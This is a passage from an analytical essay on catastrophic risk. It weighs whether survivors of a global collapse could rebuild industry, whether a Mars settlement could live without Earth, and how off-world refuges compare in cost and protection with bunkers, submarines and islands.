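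Survivors could still lose skills that depend on practice. Rodriguez cites Joseph Henrich's point that most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few learners surpass their teacher and pass on the improvement, but a small population may have no such learners. Ruins don't prevent this loss. Builders mostly stopped making concrete after the Romans, although the Pantheon was still standing. Alexander Rose, who directed a project to collect the knowledge needed to rebuild civilization, remarks in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

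### Whether industry would come back

Industrialization began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It then spread so fast that nobody elsewhere had time to develop it separately. This single case therefore can't show how rare the necessary conditions are. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrializing.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks the conditions that led to the Industrial Revolution were unusual. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that European scholars came to believe that knowledge of nature could and should improve everyday life. They wrote to each other across borders, and thinkers silenced by one ruler could move to another country. China was technically advanced but had less of this competition between ideas. If Mokyr is right, survivors with good tools could remain farmers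 for a very long time.

Mokyr's argument is about how people first came to expect steady progress, but survivors would already know that engines and vaccines are possible. Japan industrialized within about 50 years of deciding to, without repeating Europe's intellectual history, though it had foreign teachers and trade. His argument is therefore most worrying if a collapse lasts so long that people no longer believe the stories about earlier technology.

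Survivors would face a fuel problem whatever their culture. Britain industrialised using coal that was easy to reach, and people have since extracted much of the world's easily reached coal and oil. MacAskill treats this as the main exception to his optimism. In August 2022 he pointed readers to Dartnell's essay *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), which he summarised as concluding that doing so would be difficult.

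Rodriguez, whose research Lewis Dartnell supervised, is less worried. She notes that the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. But that helps only if much of the coal is still there when the collapse comes. The mine is also more than 1,000 km from the sea, which would make the coal harder to transport.

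Charcoal is the usual substitute for coal. In *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, Dartnell gives the example of Brazil, which makes iron with charcoal from fast-growing trees. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that to replace its coal with wood in 1850, Britain would have needed a forest one and a half times its own size. Survivors would have far more land per person than the Victorians, but wood is bulky and hard to move. Old solar panels would help for a while. Dartnell says they lose about 1 percent of their output a year and would be useless after a few generations, although at that rate a panel would still give half its power after 70 years. Hanson thinks resources would matter little, because past growth rates don't seem to have depended much on them. He seems too confident about coal, since all the industrial growth in his data happened with plenty of fossil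 fuel. A lack of coal seems more likely to slow industry's return than to prevent it.

Rodriguez is more worried about climate. When she published the draft more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts were probably wrong and that permanent stagnation now seemed somewhat more likely to her. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels. Farmers could move toward the poles, but they would not know the soils and seasons there.

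### Rodriguez's odds

Rodriguez tried to put numbers on recovery after survivors had lost both industry and farming. She guessed that industry normally takes about 10,000 years to follow farming, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would go:

| What differs the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover materials, minus used-up resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
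| Knowledge from books and ruins | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster. She got 100 to 3,700 years in the good case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic one. Her odds of recovering before a natural extinction were 97 to 99.99 percent. They fit a simple formula, in which μ is the yearly chance of extinction and T is the average recovery time:

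*chance of recovering first = 1 / (1 + μT)*

She took μ as 1 in 870,000, the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the survival of the genus *Homo*. With T at 30,000 years, the chance of rebuilding is 97 percent. A delay of 10,000 years barely changes that, and the chance of failure reaches 1 in 10 only when T is about 97,000 years.

Her weakest estimate is the 5 to 10 times speedup from institutions, which she calls very speculative. Mokyr argues that these institutions and values are rare, and it isn't obvious that they would outlast a few generations of foraging. Without that speedup, the second attempt could be anywhere from half as fast as the first to nine times as fast. In the worst case, T would be about 165,000 years and the chance of recovery 84 percent. The risk might also be higher than 1 in 870,000 for a few thousand people in one region. A range of roughly 85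 to 99 percent seems more reasonable than hers, though all of this assumes that the climate permits farming.

Recovery would also bring back the dangers that industry creates, including nuclear weapons. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or a few times, but doubts there are enough for many attempts.

### What past recoveries show

The Black Death killed a quarter to half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and Europe's population took a century or two to recover. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, says in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification that the survivors became taller and much richer because their labor was scarce. People in western Europe also seem to have become healthier after Rome fell, partly because they ate more meat and paid less tax.

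Other recoveries were much slower. Mexico lost perhaps 80 to 90 percent of its people in the century after the Spanish arrived in 1519, and by most estimates did not regain its earlier population until the nineteenth or twentieth century. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to track ancient populations in many parts of the world over 30,000 years. Most downturns took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000. Populations that had been through more downturns recovered faster, which suggests that a civilization that has never had a global downturn could recover more slowly.

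These cases are weak guides to a global collapse. The plague did not damage fields, tools or animals, or block sunlight. Most of the survivors were farmers, and at least half the population lived. Kemp also thinks a modern collapse would be worse than earlier ones. In *'Self-termination is most likely'* (2025), a *Guardian* interview, he says elites fighting to keep power now have nuclear weapons, and most people are too specialized to go back to farming. The publisher's description of his book, *Goliath's Curse* (2025), says a future collapse will probably be "global, swift and irreversible". "Irreversible" is harder to defend than "global" or "swift", since his own examples are societies that other people rebuilt or replaced.

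Economists have also questioned whether a population would regrow after a disaster. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests three theories of why people have children. In the Malthusian theory, a population grows until land and food run short, so it always regrows after a disaster. In the second theory, family size follows social norms, which don't change just because many people have died. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh having children against the cost. When there are fewer workers, wages rise and parents lose more income by spending time on children, so births can even fall.

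Alexandrie's summary of the final version, published in 2025, adds that if a disaster destroys people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three theories predicts recovery. Each survivor would have the same resources as before, and so as many children, and there would be fewer parents. But land would become usable again after a nuclear winter or an asteroid impact, and survivors without pensions, factories or contraceptives would live much as people did in 1700, when the Malthusian theory worked fairly well. The population would therefore probably recover after a severe collapse, though perhaps not after a milder one.

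If survivors did not rebuild, Parfit's comparison would reverse. A war that killed 99 percent of people would destroy 99 percent of the future, and killing the rest would destroy only the last 1 percent. Preventing the war would be worth far more than any refuge.

### How much "never recovers" adds

The second of the four chances that determine a refuge's value is the chance that everyone outside it dies or never recovers. If e is the chance that everyone dies, and n is the chance that survivors never recover, then:

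*second chance = e + (1 − e) × n*

For a nuclear war that puts 150 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, the earlier estimate of e was about 1 in 1,000. Suppose such a war has a 1 in 5 chance of ending industry everywhere, and that survivors would then have a 15 percent chance of never regaining it. Then n is 3 percent, and the total chance of extinction or permanent loss of industry is about 3.1 percent, roughly thirty times e alone. For another Chicxulub impact, e might be 30 percent and the collapse of industry nearly certain, so n would be 15 percent and the total about 40 percent. These inputs are guesses, but failure to recover adds proportionally much more to the risk from war than to the risk from a giant impact, because a war would almost certainly leave survivors.

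This strengthens the case for refuges less than it seems, because people emerging from a refuge onto a ruined Earth would face the same shortage of coal, damaged climate and loss of skills as the other survivors. Every reason to raise n is therefore also a reason to doubt that people from the refuge would rebuild, unless they had kept a working industry.

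## Whether a settlement on Mars could live without Earth

People on Mars would need working industry to stay alive. If they lost their oxygen plant, they would have nothing simpler to fall back on, whereas a village on Earth that loses its tractors can go back to hoes.

### Mars compared with a ruined Earth

The table compares ordinary conditions on Mars with the worst conditions on Earth after a Chicxulub-size impact and after a nuclear war that puts 150 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere. The temperatures for Earth are today's average of about 15 °C minus the simulated cooling, which is about 15 °C for the impact and 8 °C for the war.

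| | Mars today | Earth after the impact | Earth after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 95% carbon dioxide, almost no oxygen | Breathable, though smoky and dusty at first | Breathable |
| Pressure | Under 1% of Earth's | Normal | Normal |
| Average temperature | About −60 °C | About 0 °C | About 7 °C |
| Water | Ice, mostly underground or at the poles | Oceans, rivers and ice | Oceans, rivers and ice, with 45% less rain and snow |
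| Sunlight | About 43% of Earth's normal | Almost none for about 20 months | As low as 30% of normal in the north, 65% in the south |
| Radiation | About 100 times Earth's average | Near normal | Fallout near targets, more ultraviolet elsewhere |
| Gravity | 38% of Earth's | Normal | Normal |
| Soil | No organic matter, toxic salts | Fertile, but burned or frozen in places | Fertile, but frozen in much of the north |
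| Duration | Permanent | Up to 15 years | More than 10 years |

The critics' main argument is that even this ruined Earth would be easier to live on than Mars. According to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Mars colonization dream faces reality check from Nobel laureate* (2026), the Nobel-winning astronomer Michel Mayor made this case by citing Mars's thin air, cold, radiation and toxic soil, and said that no other planet could be a "lifeboat" for humanity. SpaceX's *Mars & Beyond* is more optimistic, describing the planet as "a little cold, but we can warm it up."

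Mars and a ruined Earth differ most in what happens when something breaks. A crack in the wall of a Martian dome could kill everyone inside within minutes, while people in a shelter on Earth with a broken door would get cold but could repair it. Almost any machine that could keep people alive on Mars would also work on Earth, where conditions would be less demanding.

Mars does better than Earth in only one row of the table. After a giant impact, Mars would get far more sunlight than Earth, so its greenhouses could keep growing food through the 20 months when greenhouses on Earth were dark.

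Supporters reply that the critics compare the two places but overlook how prepared the people in them would be. Settlers on Mars would already live behind sealed walls, with their own air and food and years of practice at maintaining both. Most survivors on Earth would start with a few days' food in a burning or freezing city, surrounded by other hungry people. This seems partly right, since a prepared group in a terrible place can easily outlast an unprepared group in a better one. But the argument doesn't apply to people on Earth who have prepared just as well, and it assumes that the settlers no longer need anything from Earth.

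### What the settlers would have to make

Air and water are the easiest needs to meet. From 2021 to 2023, the MOXIE device on NASA's Perseverance rover made oxygen from Martian carbon dioxide, at up to 12 grams an hour. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) uses space station data showing that a person needs 5.88 kg of oxygen a week, or about 35 grams an hour. A larger version of MOXIE could therefore supply a settlement, as long as someone could replace its compressor and ceramic cells when they wore out. Settlers could dig up ice for water and recycle it. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of its water. At that rate, a person using 28 liters a week would lose only about half a liter.

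Food is harder to provide. Arguello and colleagues note that nobody yet has a sustainable way to grow it in low gravity. They allow each person 10.5 kg of food a week, and good launch windows to Mars come only every 26 months, so each settler would need about 1.2 tonnes per delivery. Starship, the SpaceX rocket meant for Mars, should carry at least 100 tonnes, so one ship could feed about 85 people until the next delivery. A million people would need about 12,000 ships each time, so a large settlement would have to grow its own food.

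Lamps use 100 kilowatt-hours a day to grow one person's food, or a little over 4 kilowatts around the clock. NASA has studied small reactors that would supply up to 10 kilowatts for at least ten years, enough to light crops for two people. Glass greenhouses would need much less power but would get less than half the sunlight they would on Earth, and sometimes almost none. In 2018 a planet-wide dust storm blocked so much light that the solar-powered Opportunity rover stopped working for good. Solar panels also wear out, and making new ones means purifying silicon at very high temperatures. Reactors would need enriched uranium from Earth, or a mine and an enrichment plant on Mars.

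All of these systems need spare parts. In 2014 a team at MIT assessed Mars One, a Dutch venture that planned a permanent settlement and later went bankrupt. The team calculated that after about 11 years, spare parts would make up 62 percent of the mass arriving from Earth, because each new crew added equipment that could break. Settlers could print or machine many parts themselves, but without Earth they would also have to make the metal powder and plastic, and eventually the printers.

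Medicines and computer chips weigh very little, so a settlement could store years of both, but they are among the hardest things to make. Insulin keeps for only two or three years in a refrigerator, and a settler with type 1 diabetes would die within weeks of the last dose. Chips can last for decades if they stay cool and shielded from radiation, but the machines that make the most advanced ones contain more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Settlers could manage with much simpler chips, like those of the 1970s, but even these require very pure silicon, special gases and light-sensitive chemicals, each of which needs its own industry.

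A settlement might therefore make 99 percent of its supplies by weight and still be unable to live without Earth. Heavy supplies, such as air, water and building materials, are mostly simple to make, so progress would look fast at first, but the last one percent could take much longer.

### How many people it would take

Arguello and colleagues estimated that a Mars settlement must start with at least 22 people to be stable, which they defined as never staying below 10 people for more than a year and a half during 28 years. Their computer model gave each settler a personality type and a set of skills, then simulated accidents, missed deliveries and the stress of living together. In the simulations, the most agreeable settlers lasted longest and the most neurotic died soonest.

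The figure of 22 settlers shows very little about self-sufficiency. In the model, food arrives from Earth every 78 weeks, sometimes with four new settlers. The model also assumes steady power from a generator like the one on the Perseverance rover, which produces about 110 watts, enough for a couple of laptops. Some of the results seem to be due to chance, since the team ran the model only five times, and groups of 26 and 38 failed although 22 succeeded. At most, the result suggests that 22 people might be enough to keep a mine staffed with regular help from Earth.

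Jean-Marc Salotti, whose work on 100 km asteroids came up earlier, did try to answer the harder question. In 2020 he calculated that 110 people could survive on Mars with no further deliveries. His method compares the work a settlement must do with the time its people have. A lone settler would have to do everything, but a group can share an oxygen plant or a dome, so each person's share shrinks as the group grows. If a job would take one person r hours a year, then in a group of n people each person's share is:

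*share of the job = r / n^α*

The exponent α measures how well people can share a job. Salotti put it at 0.7 for making oxygen, so in a group of 110 each person does about a twenty-seventh of what a lone settler would do. For building homes he put it at 0.3, so each person does about a quarter. The settlement can survive once each person's shares of all the jobs add up to less than the time that person has. At 110 people, about half of the remaining work is social, such as raising children, cooking and health care.

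He appears to have miscalculated the time available for work. He assumed that people spend 10 hours a day sleeping, eating and resting, and that a quarter of the population can't work. Three quarters of the remaining 14 hours is 10.5 hours, but he used 7.5, which is three quarters of the 10 hours of rest. With 10.5 hours, and exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, the minimum would fall to between about 35 and 70 people.

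Underestimating the work would matter much more. Salotti estimated the hours for each job himself, and no one has done most of these jobs on Mars. If the work took ten times as long as he assumed, the same formula would give a minimum of between 3,000 and 240,000 people. The method is useful, but its result depends almost entirely on these untested estimates.

He also assumed that the settlers would do without computers and robots, because these last only about ten years, but would still make their own spacesuits and solar cells. They would start with a finished base and breathe air that was 80 percent oxygen at about a third of Earth's pressure. He acknowledged that the suits and solar cells would be difficult to make. I find it hard to believe that 110 people, many of them children, could make working solar cells without a computer while also growing all their food.

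Elon Musk's figure is far higher. In a 2017 paper he wrote that a self-sustaining city would need at least a million people and take 40 to 100 years to build, according to Fortune (2017). At 100 passengers per ship, that is 10,000 trips, or 200 to 500 at every launch opportunity, not counting cargo. Musk has not published a calculation behind the million. He told *Aeon* in 2014 that even a million people would have to be incredibly productive, because they would need to recreate Earth's whole industrial base in a much harsher place.

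He has a good standard for success, though, which is whether the settlement would die out if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. Inverse's *SpaceX Mars city* reports that he calls this the "acid test". He was still using it in May 2025, when he told SpaceX staff it was the "fundamental fork in the road for human destiny", according to a transcript from kyiv.news (2025).

Salotti's estimate of 110 settlers is close to Frédéric Marin's genetic minimum of 98 only by coincidence. Skills are harder to bring to Mars than genes. Every settler carries a full set of genes, a few dozen unrelated people carry most of the common variants, and a small settlement could also bring frozen sperm and embryos. But nobody has more than a small part of the skills that an industrial society uses, and skills can't be stored in the same way. The US government's list of occupations has 867 entries. If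 a settlement needed three people in each, so that one death didn't end a trade, and half of its people worked in these occupations, it would need about 5,200 people. That is probably too low, since a single entry can cover dozens of separate skills, and a factory needs far more than three workers.

Small countries suggest that a self-sufficient settlement would need many people. Iceland has about 390,000 people, plenty of energy and breathable air, yet it imports its cars, its chips and most of its medicines. It does so partly because importing is cheaper, so Icelanders might be able to make simpler versions themselves. Robots could reduce the number of workers a settlement needs, but the settlement would also have to make the robots.

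Survivors on Earth can do without most of these trades, so the minimum population they need is close to the genetic minimum. A settlement on Mars would have to meet the industrial minimum, which seems more likely to be tens or hundreds of thousands of people than hundreds.

### What closed habitats have shown

Biosphere 2, a sealed structure in Arizona, is still the longest trial of a closed habitat with people inside. Its crew farmed about a fifth of a hectare under glass and grew roughly 80 percent of their food over two years. They were hungry for much of that time, and the men lost about 18 percent of their weight. Most of the pollinating insects died, while ants and cockroaches multiplied. Oxygen ran low because soil bacteria were turning it into carbon dioxide, but the staff were puzzled for months because the carbon dioxide did not build up in the air as it should have. The bare concrete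 walls were absorbing the carbon dioxide.

The MIT study of Mars One found that if the settlers grew all their food in their living space, the crops would instead make too much oxygen and create a fire hazard. Earth's atmosphere is so large that such imbalances take thousands of years to matter, but in a dome they matter within weeks or months.

Smaller trials went better. In the early 1970s, three people at a time lived for a total of 180 days in BIOS-3, a sealed steel building in Siberia where wheat and algae renewed the air. In 2017 and 2018, eight volunteers in Beijing took turns living in Lunar Palace 1 over 370 days and recycled about 98 percent of the materials they used. These results are encouraging for air, water and part of the food supply. But no trial has lasted close to a generation, all three habitats drew electricity from outside, and the crews had hospitals nearby and didn't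 have to make replacement parts such as pumps.

### Having children in weak gravity

Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Mars's gravity, which is 38 percent of Earth's, because no mammal has ever gone through pregnancy or grown up in it. The only people who have lived in partial gravity are the 12 men who walked on the Moon, and none stayed longer than about three days.

The animal evidence comes from weightlessness, which is a harsher test than Martian gravity. In 1983 Soviet scientists flew pregnant rats for five days, and the rats gave birth to live young after landing. In 2023 Japanese researchers reported that mouse embryos had developed normally for four days on the space station. On a 1998 shuttle flight, however, about half of the youngest rat pups died, mostly because their mothers stopped caring for them. Astronauts in orbit lose more than 1 percent of the bone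 in their hips each month, even with exercise. Martian gravity might be much less harmful than weightlessness, or only slightly less. A centrifuge in orbit could test this by keeping mice at 38 percent of Earth's gravity for several generations, preferably before anyone builds a city on Mars.

Radiation would add to the risk. Someone who spent nine months on the surface without shielding would receive about 180 millisieverts, and the American limit for a pregnant radiation worker is 5. Covering the homes with several meters of soil would block most of the radiation, but people would have to live underground. Salotti suggested that survivors might accept thinner shielding, and lose three to five years of life, to have windows. That may be reasonable for adults, but it is much worse for children and pregnant women.

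Even if the first babies were healthy, settlers would have to wait 20 years or more to find out whether those children could have children themselves. People raised on Mars might also be unable to resettle Earth, because their bones and hearts would have developed in Martian gravity and they would weigh 2.6 times as much here.

### Where the plans stand in late 2026

SpaceX now plans to build on the Moon first. On February 8, 2026, Musk wrote that a "self-growing city" might take less than 10 years there but would take more than 20 on Mars. His reason, quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026), is that ships can leave for the Moon every 10 days and arrive in two days, while a trip to Mars takes six months. SpaceX had earlier aimed to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*.

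Musk's latest dates come from an interview reported on December 8 in 凤凰网's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026). He expects an uncrewed Starship to land on Mars in five or six years. He hopes to land one on the Moon in 2028, and sees a good chance of landing people there by the end of that year. Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026) reports that in July he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, and admitted that the number was rather outrageous.

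Musk's predictions about when ships and people would reach Mars have been unreliable. According to mceglowski's chronology in *Musk on Mars*, he said in 2012 that the first people would probably arrive between 2024 and 2027, and in 2015 he planned to send an automated ship by 2020. If the new schedule holds, the first uncrewed ship will land in 2031 or 2032.

The third generation of SpaceX's Starship rocket first flew in May this year and had reached orbit by October, though Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, wrote that it still had major capabilities to demonstrate before full missions to the Moon or Mars. On November 14 the launch tower caught a returning ship for the first time, after a 22.5-hour flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX aims to make launches cheap by reusing both parts of the rocket.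 *The Mars Delusion* (Wismayer, 2026) reports that the company has already cut the price of reaching orbit from more than $54,000 per kilogram in the shuttle era to around $1,500.

Ships bound for Mars must also refuel in orbit. Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* cites an estimate of 12 tanker launches per ship. At that rate, feeding a million settlers from Earth would take nearly 200 launches a day.

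The US government has also put the Moon first. According to The Space Review's *Musk’s Moon mania*, an executive order of December 2025 calls for landing Americans there by 2028 and starting a permanent outpost by 2030, and mentions Mars only in passing. NASA has hired SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin to build the landers. NASA astronauts flew around the Moon earlier this year, but none has landed there since 1972.

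SpaceX, which went public in 2026, wrote in its prospectus, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’* (Condon, 2026) reports that part of Musk's pay depends on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. That condition, as quoted, doesn't include Musk's own test of whether the colony could survive without Earth. *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (Wang, 2026) reports that SpaceX had warned investors in an earlier filing that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable.

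The Moon is a better place to practice living away from Earth than to become independent of it. Robert Zubrin, the best-known advocate of settling Mars, called the change of plan a huge mistake, partly because he thinks the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. It has very little carbon or nitrogen, which plants and people are made of, and its gravity is only 16 percent of Earth's. Its nights last about 14 days, so crops would need lamps for half of every month. Salotti thought that 110 people might be too few there for that reason. Musk himself says that fuel is relatively scarce on the Moon. Frequent deliveries from Earth would speed up the building of a city there, but they would make it easy to put off learning to live without them.

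## What an off-world refuge adds beyond refuges on Earth

Even a self-sufficient settlement off Earth would matter only if every refuge on Earth failed. In 2015 Beckstead reviewed the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed as threats to the species and asked in which of them a refuge on Earth would matter. His answers give a baseline for judging a refuge on Mars.

In his analysis, building a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge live through it, and they then have some advantage that lets them restore civilization when the survivors outside could not do it without them. He did not require the refuge to run forever. People in a bunker need only outlast the disaster, because they can then open the door and start farming. Settlers on Mars would have to keep their city going indefinitely or fly home.

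### Which catastrophes leave work for a refuge

Most catastrophes fail Beckstead's test. Earthquakes and hurricanes do too little damage, while a hostile superintelligence or alien invasion able to kill everyone else could easily kill the people in the refuge too. Climate change or a nearby exploding star might damage Earth for so long that waiting underground would not help.

Beckstead classed asteroid impacts, nuclear winters and huge volcanic eruptions as food crises. A refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the grain and livestock left in the world, but if the refuge was secret, isolated and well stocked, they might be the only stores that nobody fought over. Beckstead thought this conceivable but perhaps unlikely, since an armed group could survive in the same way by seizing and holding a few grain elevators. After a collapse of society, the people in a refuge would be a small share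 of the survivors with useful skills. Their advantage would be having farmers, tools and food in one place under one organization while other survivors were scattered.

The strongest argument for a refuge would be a catastrophe that only the people inside it survived, but Beckstead found just two candidates, a disease designed to kill everyone and cobalt bombs, and he doubted both. He guessed that work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food would do more good than refuges.

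Some of these verdicts change if the refuge is on Mars.

| Catastrophe | Beckstead on refuges | A refuge on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, hurricanes | Too little damage to need one | No change |
| Impacts, nuclear winter, supervolcanoes | Might help a few people keep their food | Little change, except for very large impacts |
| Collapse of society | Might help survivors organize | Too far away to help quickly |
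| Engineered pandemic | Sole survivors possible but unlikely | Better protected |
| Cobalt bombs | Sole survivors possible but unlikely | Better protected |
| Climate change, exploding stars | Damage lasts too long | Settlers would not have to return |
| Accidents in physics experiments, runaway nanorobots | Refuge dies too | Might escape some of them |
| Hostile AI, alien invasion | Refuge dies too | Little change |

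Distance helps most against engineered pathogens. To kill everyone on Earth, a disease would have to reach more than a hundred peoples who avoid outsiders. Beckstead thought this would take a special effort, such as spraying the pathogen from aircraft or designing one that animals carry, and neither method would reach Mars. The voyage also takes about six months, so a fast-acting disease would cause symptoms before arrival. The Moon is two days away and offers much less protection.

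A slow disease is harder to keep out. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green's 2017 study of submarines, mentions slow-acting biological weapons that resemble AIDS. Passengers who seemed healthy could carry such a disease to Mars years before anyone noticed it, and an attacker could send it there deliberately. Everyone there would be breathing recycled air in sealed rooms. Even if the settlers stayed healthy, they could not safely return to Earth while animals there still carried the disease.

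Beckstead also considered a pandemic that left only isolated peoples alive. If Joel Mokyr is right that industrial society needed an unusual set of ideas and institutions, those survivors might never industrialize. People in a refuge might then be the only ones able to restore industry. A Mars city would suit this role better than a bunker, because it would have needed its own industry to survive.

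Cobalt bombs, which the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1950, would contaminate Earth for far longer than ordinary nuclear weapons. The explosion would turn the bomb's cobalt casing into cobalt-60, whose radiation halves every 5.3 years. Cobalt-60 would take 53 years to weaken about a thousandfold, which ordinary fallout does in two weeks. Jebari (2014) estimates in *Existential Risks* that the contamination would stay lethal for about 60 years. People in a bunker would have to grow food underground all that time, but the radiation would not reach settlers on Mars.

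It is doubtful that cobalt bombs could kill everyone. A 1950 analysis found that they were unlikely to spread the radioactive material evenly enough to do so, and Beckstead reports that a more recent unpublished analysis reached a similar conclusion. No country is publicly known to have built one. Turchin and Green take the danger more seriously because of Status-6, a Russian nuclear torpedo that they describe as a cobalt weapon, though Russia has not confirmed that it carries cobalt.

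Settlers on Mars could also survive thousands of years of damage to Earth, but this matters only if Earth became harder to live on than Mars. Even extreme global warming would probably leave the poles easier to live on than Mars. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think that most disasters people could survive in a refuge on the Moon or Mars are also survivable in a good refuge on Earth. Their three exceptions are massive and irreversible warming, many lethal diseases persisting in the environment, and very large impacts.

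A giant impact is the clearest case in which an off-world refuge would add protection, because no bunker would survive the 100 km asteroids that Salotti studied. But Turchin and Green's submarine study takes impacts of that size to be about 30 times rarer than 10 km ones, which works out at one every three billion years. No known near-Earth asteroid is 50 km wide.

By the same ratio, an off-world refuge adds little protection against impacts. If refuges on Earth can cope with a 10 km impact but not a 100 km one, they cover about 97 percent of the impacts large enough to call for a refuge. Turchin and Green warn that other dangers may not follow this pattern, and a hostile superintelligence is an obvious example.

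Moving to Mars would probably not be enough to escape such a superintelligence. Turchin and Green suggest that it might not hunt down small, remote groups that posed no threat, at least at first. In that case, a village on a remote island would be nearly as safe as a city on Mars. If it did hunt them down, Mars would be a poor hiding place, because a radio signal gets there in 3 to 22 minutes and the settlers' air supply would depend on computers.

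A war that spread into space would threaten the city directly. The city would probably belong to one side or be allied with it, everyone would know where it was, and its domes would be easy to breach. Until the city could support itself, an enemy could destroy it just by stopping its deliveries.

### Refuges on Earth and what they cost

Jason Matheny suggested in 2007 that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. He knew of bunkers for governments, but of no remote, self-sufficient refuge that was permanently occupied. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposed a standard of "surface independence", or complete isolation from Earth's surface. A refuge could meet this standard underground, underwater or in space.

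Jebari proposed an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40. Most would serve through a random draft, like jury duty. Every year or so, a new group would replace them after first spending several weeks in quarantine. The refuge would always be occupied because people fleeing an outbreak could otherwise bring in a disease with a long incubation period. A small nuclear reactor would power lamps to grow food for decades, and opening the door might require a majority vote.

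Jebari compared the cost of an underground refuge with that of a Moon colony. A 2009 estimate for a four-person lunar base was $35 billion, plus $7.35 billion a year. Jebari scaled this up to 80 people, his minimum for repopulating Earth, and got $700 billion, plus about $150 billion a year. For the underground refuge, he started from the $2 billion price of an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor, as the refuge would, and houses 155 people. He allowed for a cost ten times higher.

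| Refuge | People | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines with more women, seeds and tools aboard | About 1,000 | $1 million to $100 million |
| One retired submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 200–500 | $2 billion |
| Jebari's underground refuge | About 150 | $2 billion to $20 billion |
| Ten new submarines, each with an island port | 2,000–5,000 | $200 billion |
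| Jebari's Moon colony | 80 | $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year |
| Turchin and Green's space refuge | A submarine crew or more | Over $1 trillion |

These figures are rough. Jebari's scaling leaves out the savings from sharing equipment among more people, and launches have become cheaper since, but his Moon colony also lacks the industry it would need to be self-sufficient. Suppose a refuge on Earth costs $20 billion and one on Mars costs $1 trillion. Even if the Mars refuge were certain to save humanity, the Earth refuge would be the better buy per dollar if it had more than a 2 percent chance of doing so.

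Submarines are not ideal refuges either. An Ohio-class submarine could carry 1,416 tonnes of supplies in place of its 24 missiles, enough to last its crew five years at 5 kg per person per day. But no crew is known to have stayed underwater for more than about three months, and Turchin and Green think five years is the longest a submarine could last without an overhaul in port. They put the chance that submarine refuges would ensure human survival at 1 to 10 percent, depending on the disaster.

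Islands suit disasters that are milder but last longer. Turchin and Green picked 15 candidate refuges from about a million islands. One of the best is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 residents, 3,000 sheep, deep harbors and no airport. A tsunami or an infected bird could still reach it, so they suggest combining islands with bunkers and submarines. Another candidate is Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, where a research station already simulates life on Mars. Turchin and Green argue that if people cannot build a self-sustaining base there, they cannot build one on Mars. An attempt on Devon Island would cost far less than a Mars settlement and would test much of the same equipment.

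Some refuges on Earth have already worked, at least for a while. American Samoa closed itself off during the 1918 flu pandemic and had no deaths. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia, which both kept COVID-19 very rare for the first two years of the pandemic. GCRI notes that people in both places lived relatively normal lives, even though China has long land borders and Western Australia is only part of a country. Such a refuge holds millions of people and much of an industrial economy. But China later struggled to contain the more contagious Omicron variant, so a pathogen designed to spread might get past such borders.

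The strongest argument for Mars is its distance, which Jebari concedes no place on Earth can match. Only distance protects against a risk that would reach every refuge on Earth. Baum and colleagues also point out that a refuge could share the cost of missions that would fly anyway for scientific, political or commercial reasons, so its own cost might be a small part of the trillion dollars. That works only if the missions' sponsors also pay for self-sufficiency, which a scientific base or a mine does not need.

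### An estimate for three catastrophes

The table multiplies the four probabilities that determine a refuge's gain, giving a low and a high case for each of three catastrophes over 100 years. It generously assumes the settlement is finished today.

| Catastrophe | Chance it happens | Everyone else dies or never recovers | Settlement survives | Its people repopulate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
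| 10 km impact, low | 1 in 120 million | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 120 billion |
| 10 km impact, high | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 50% | 90% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Full-scale nuclear war, low | 3% | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 1 in 8 million |
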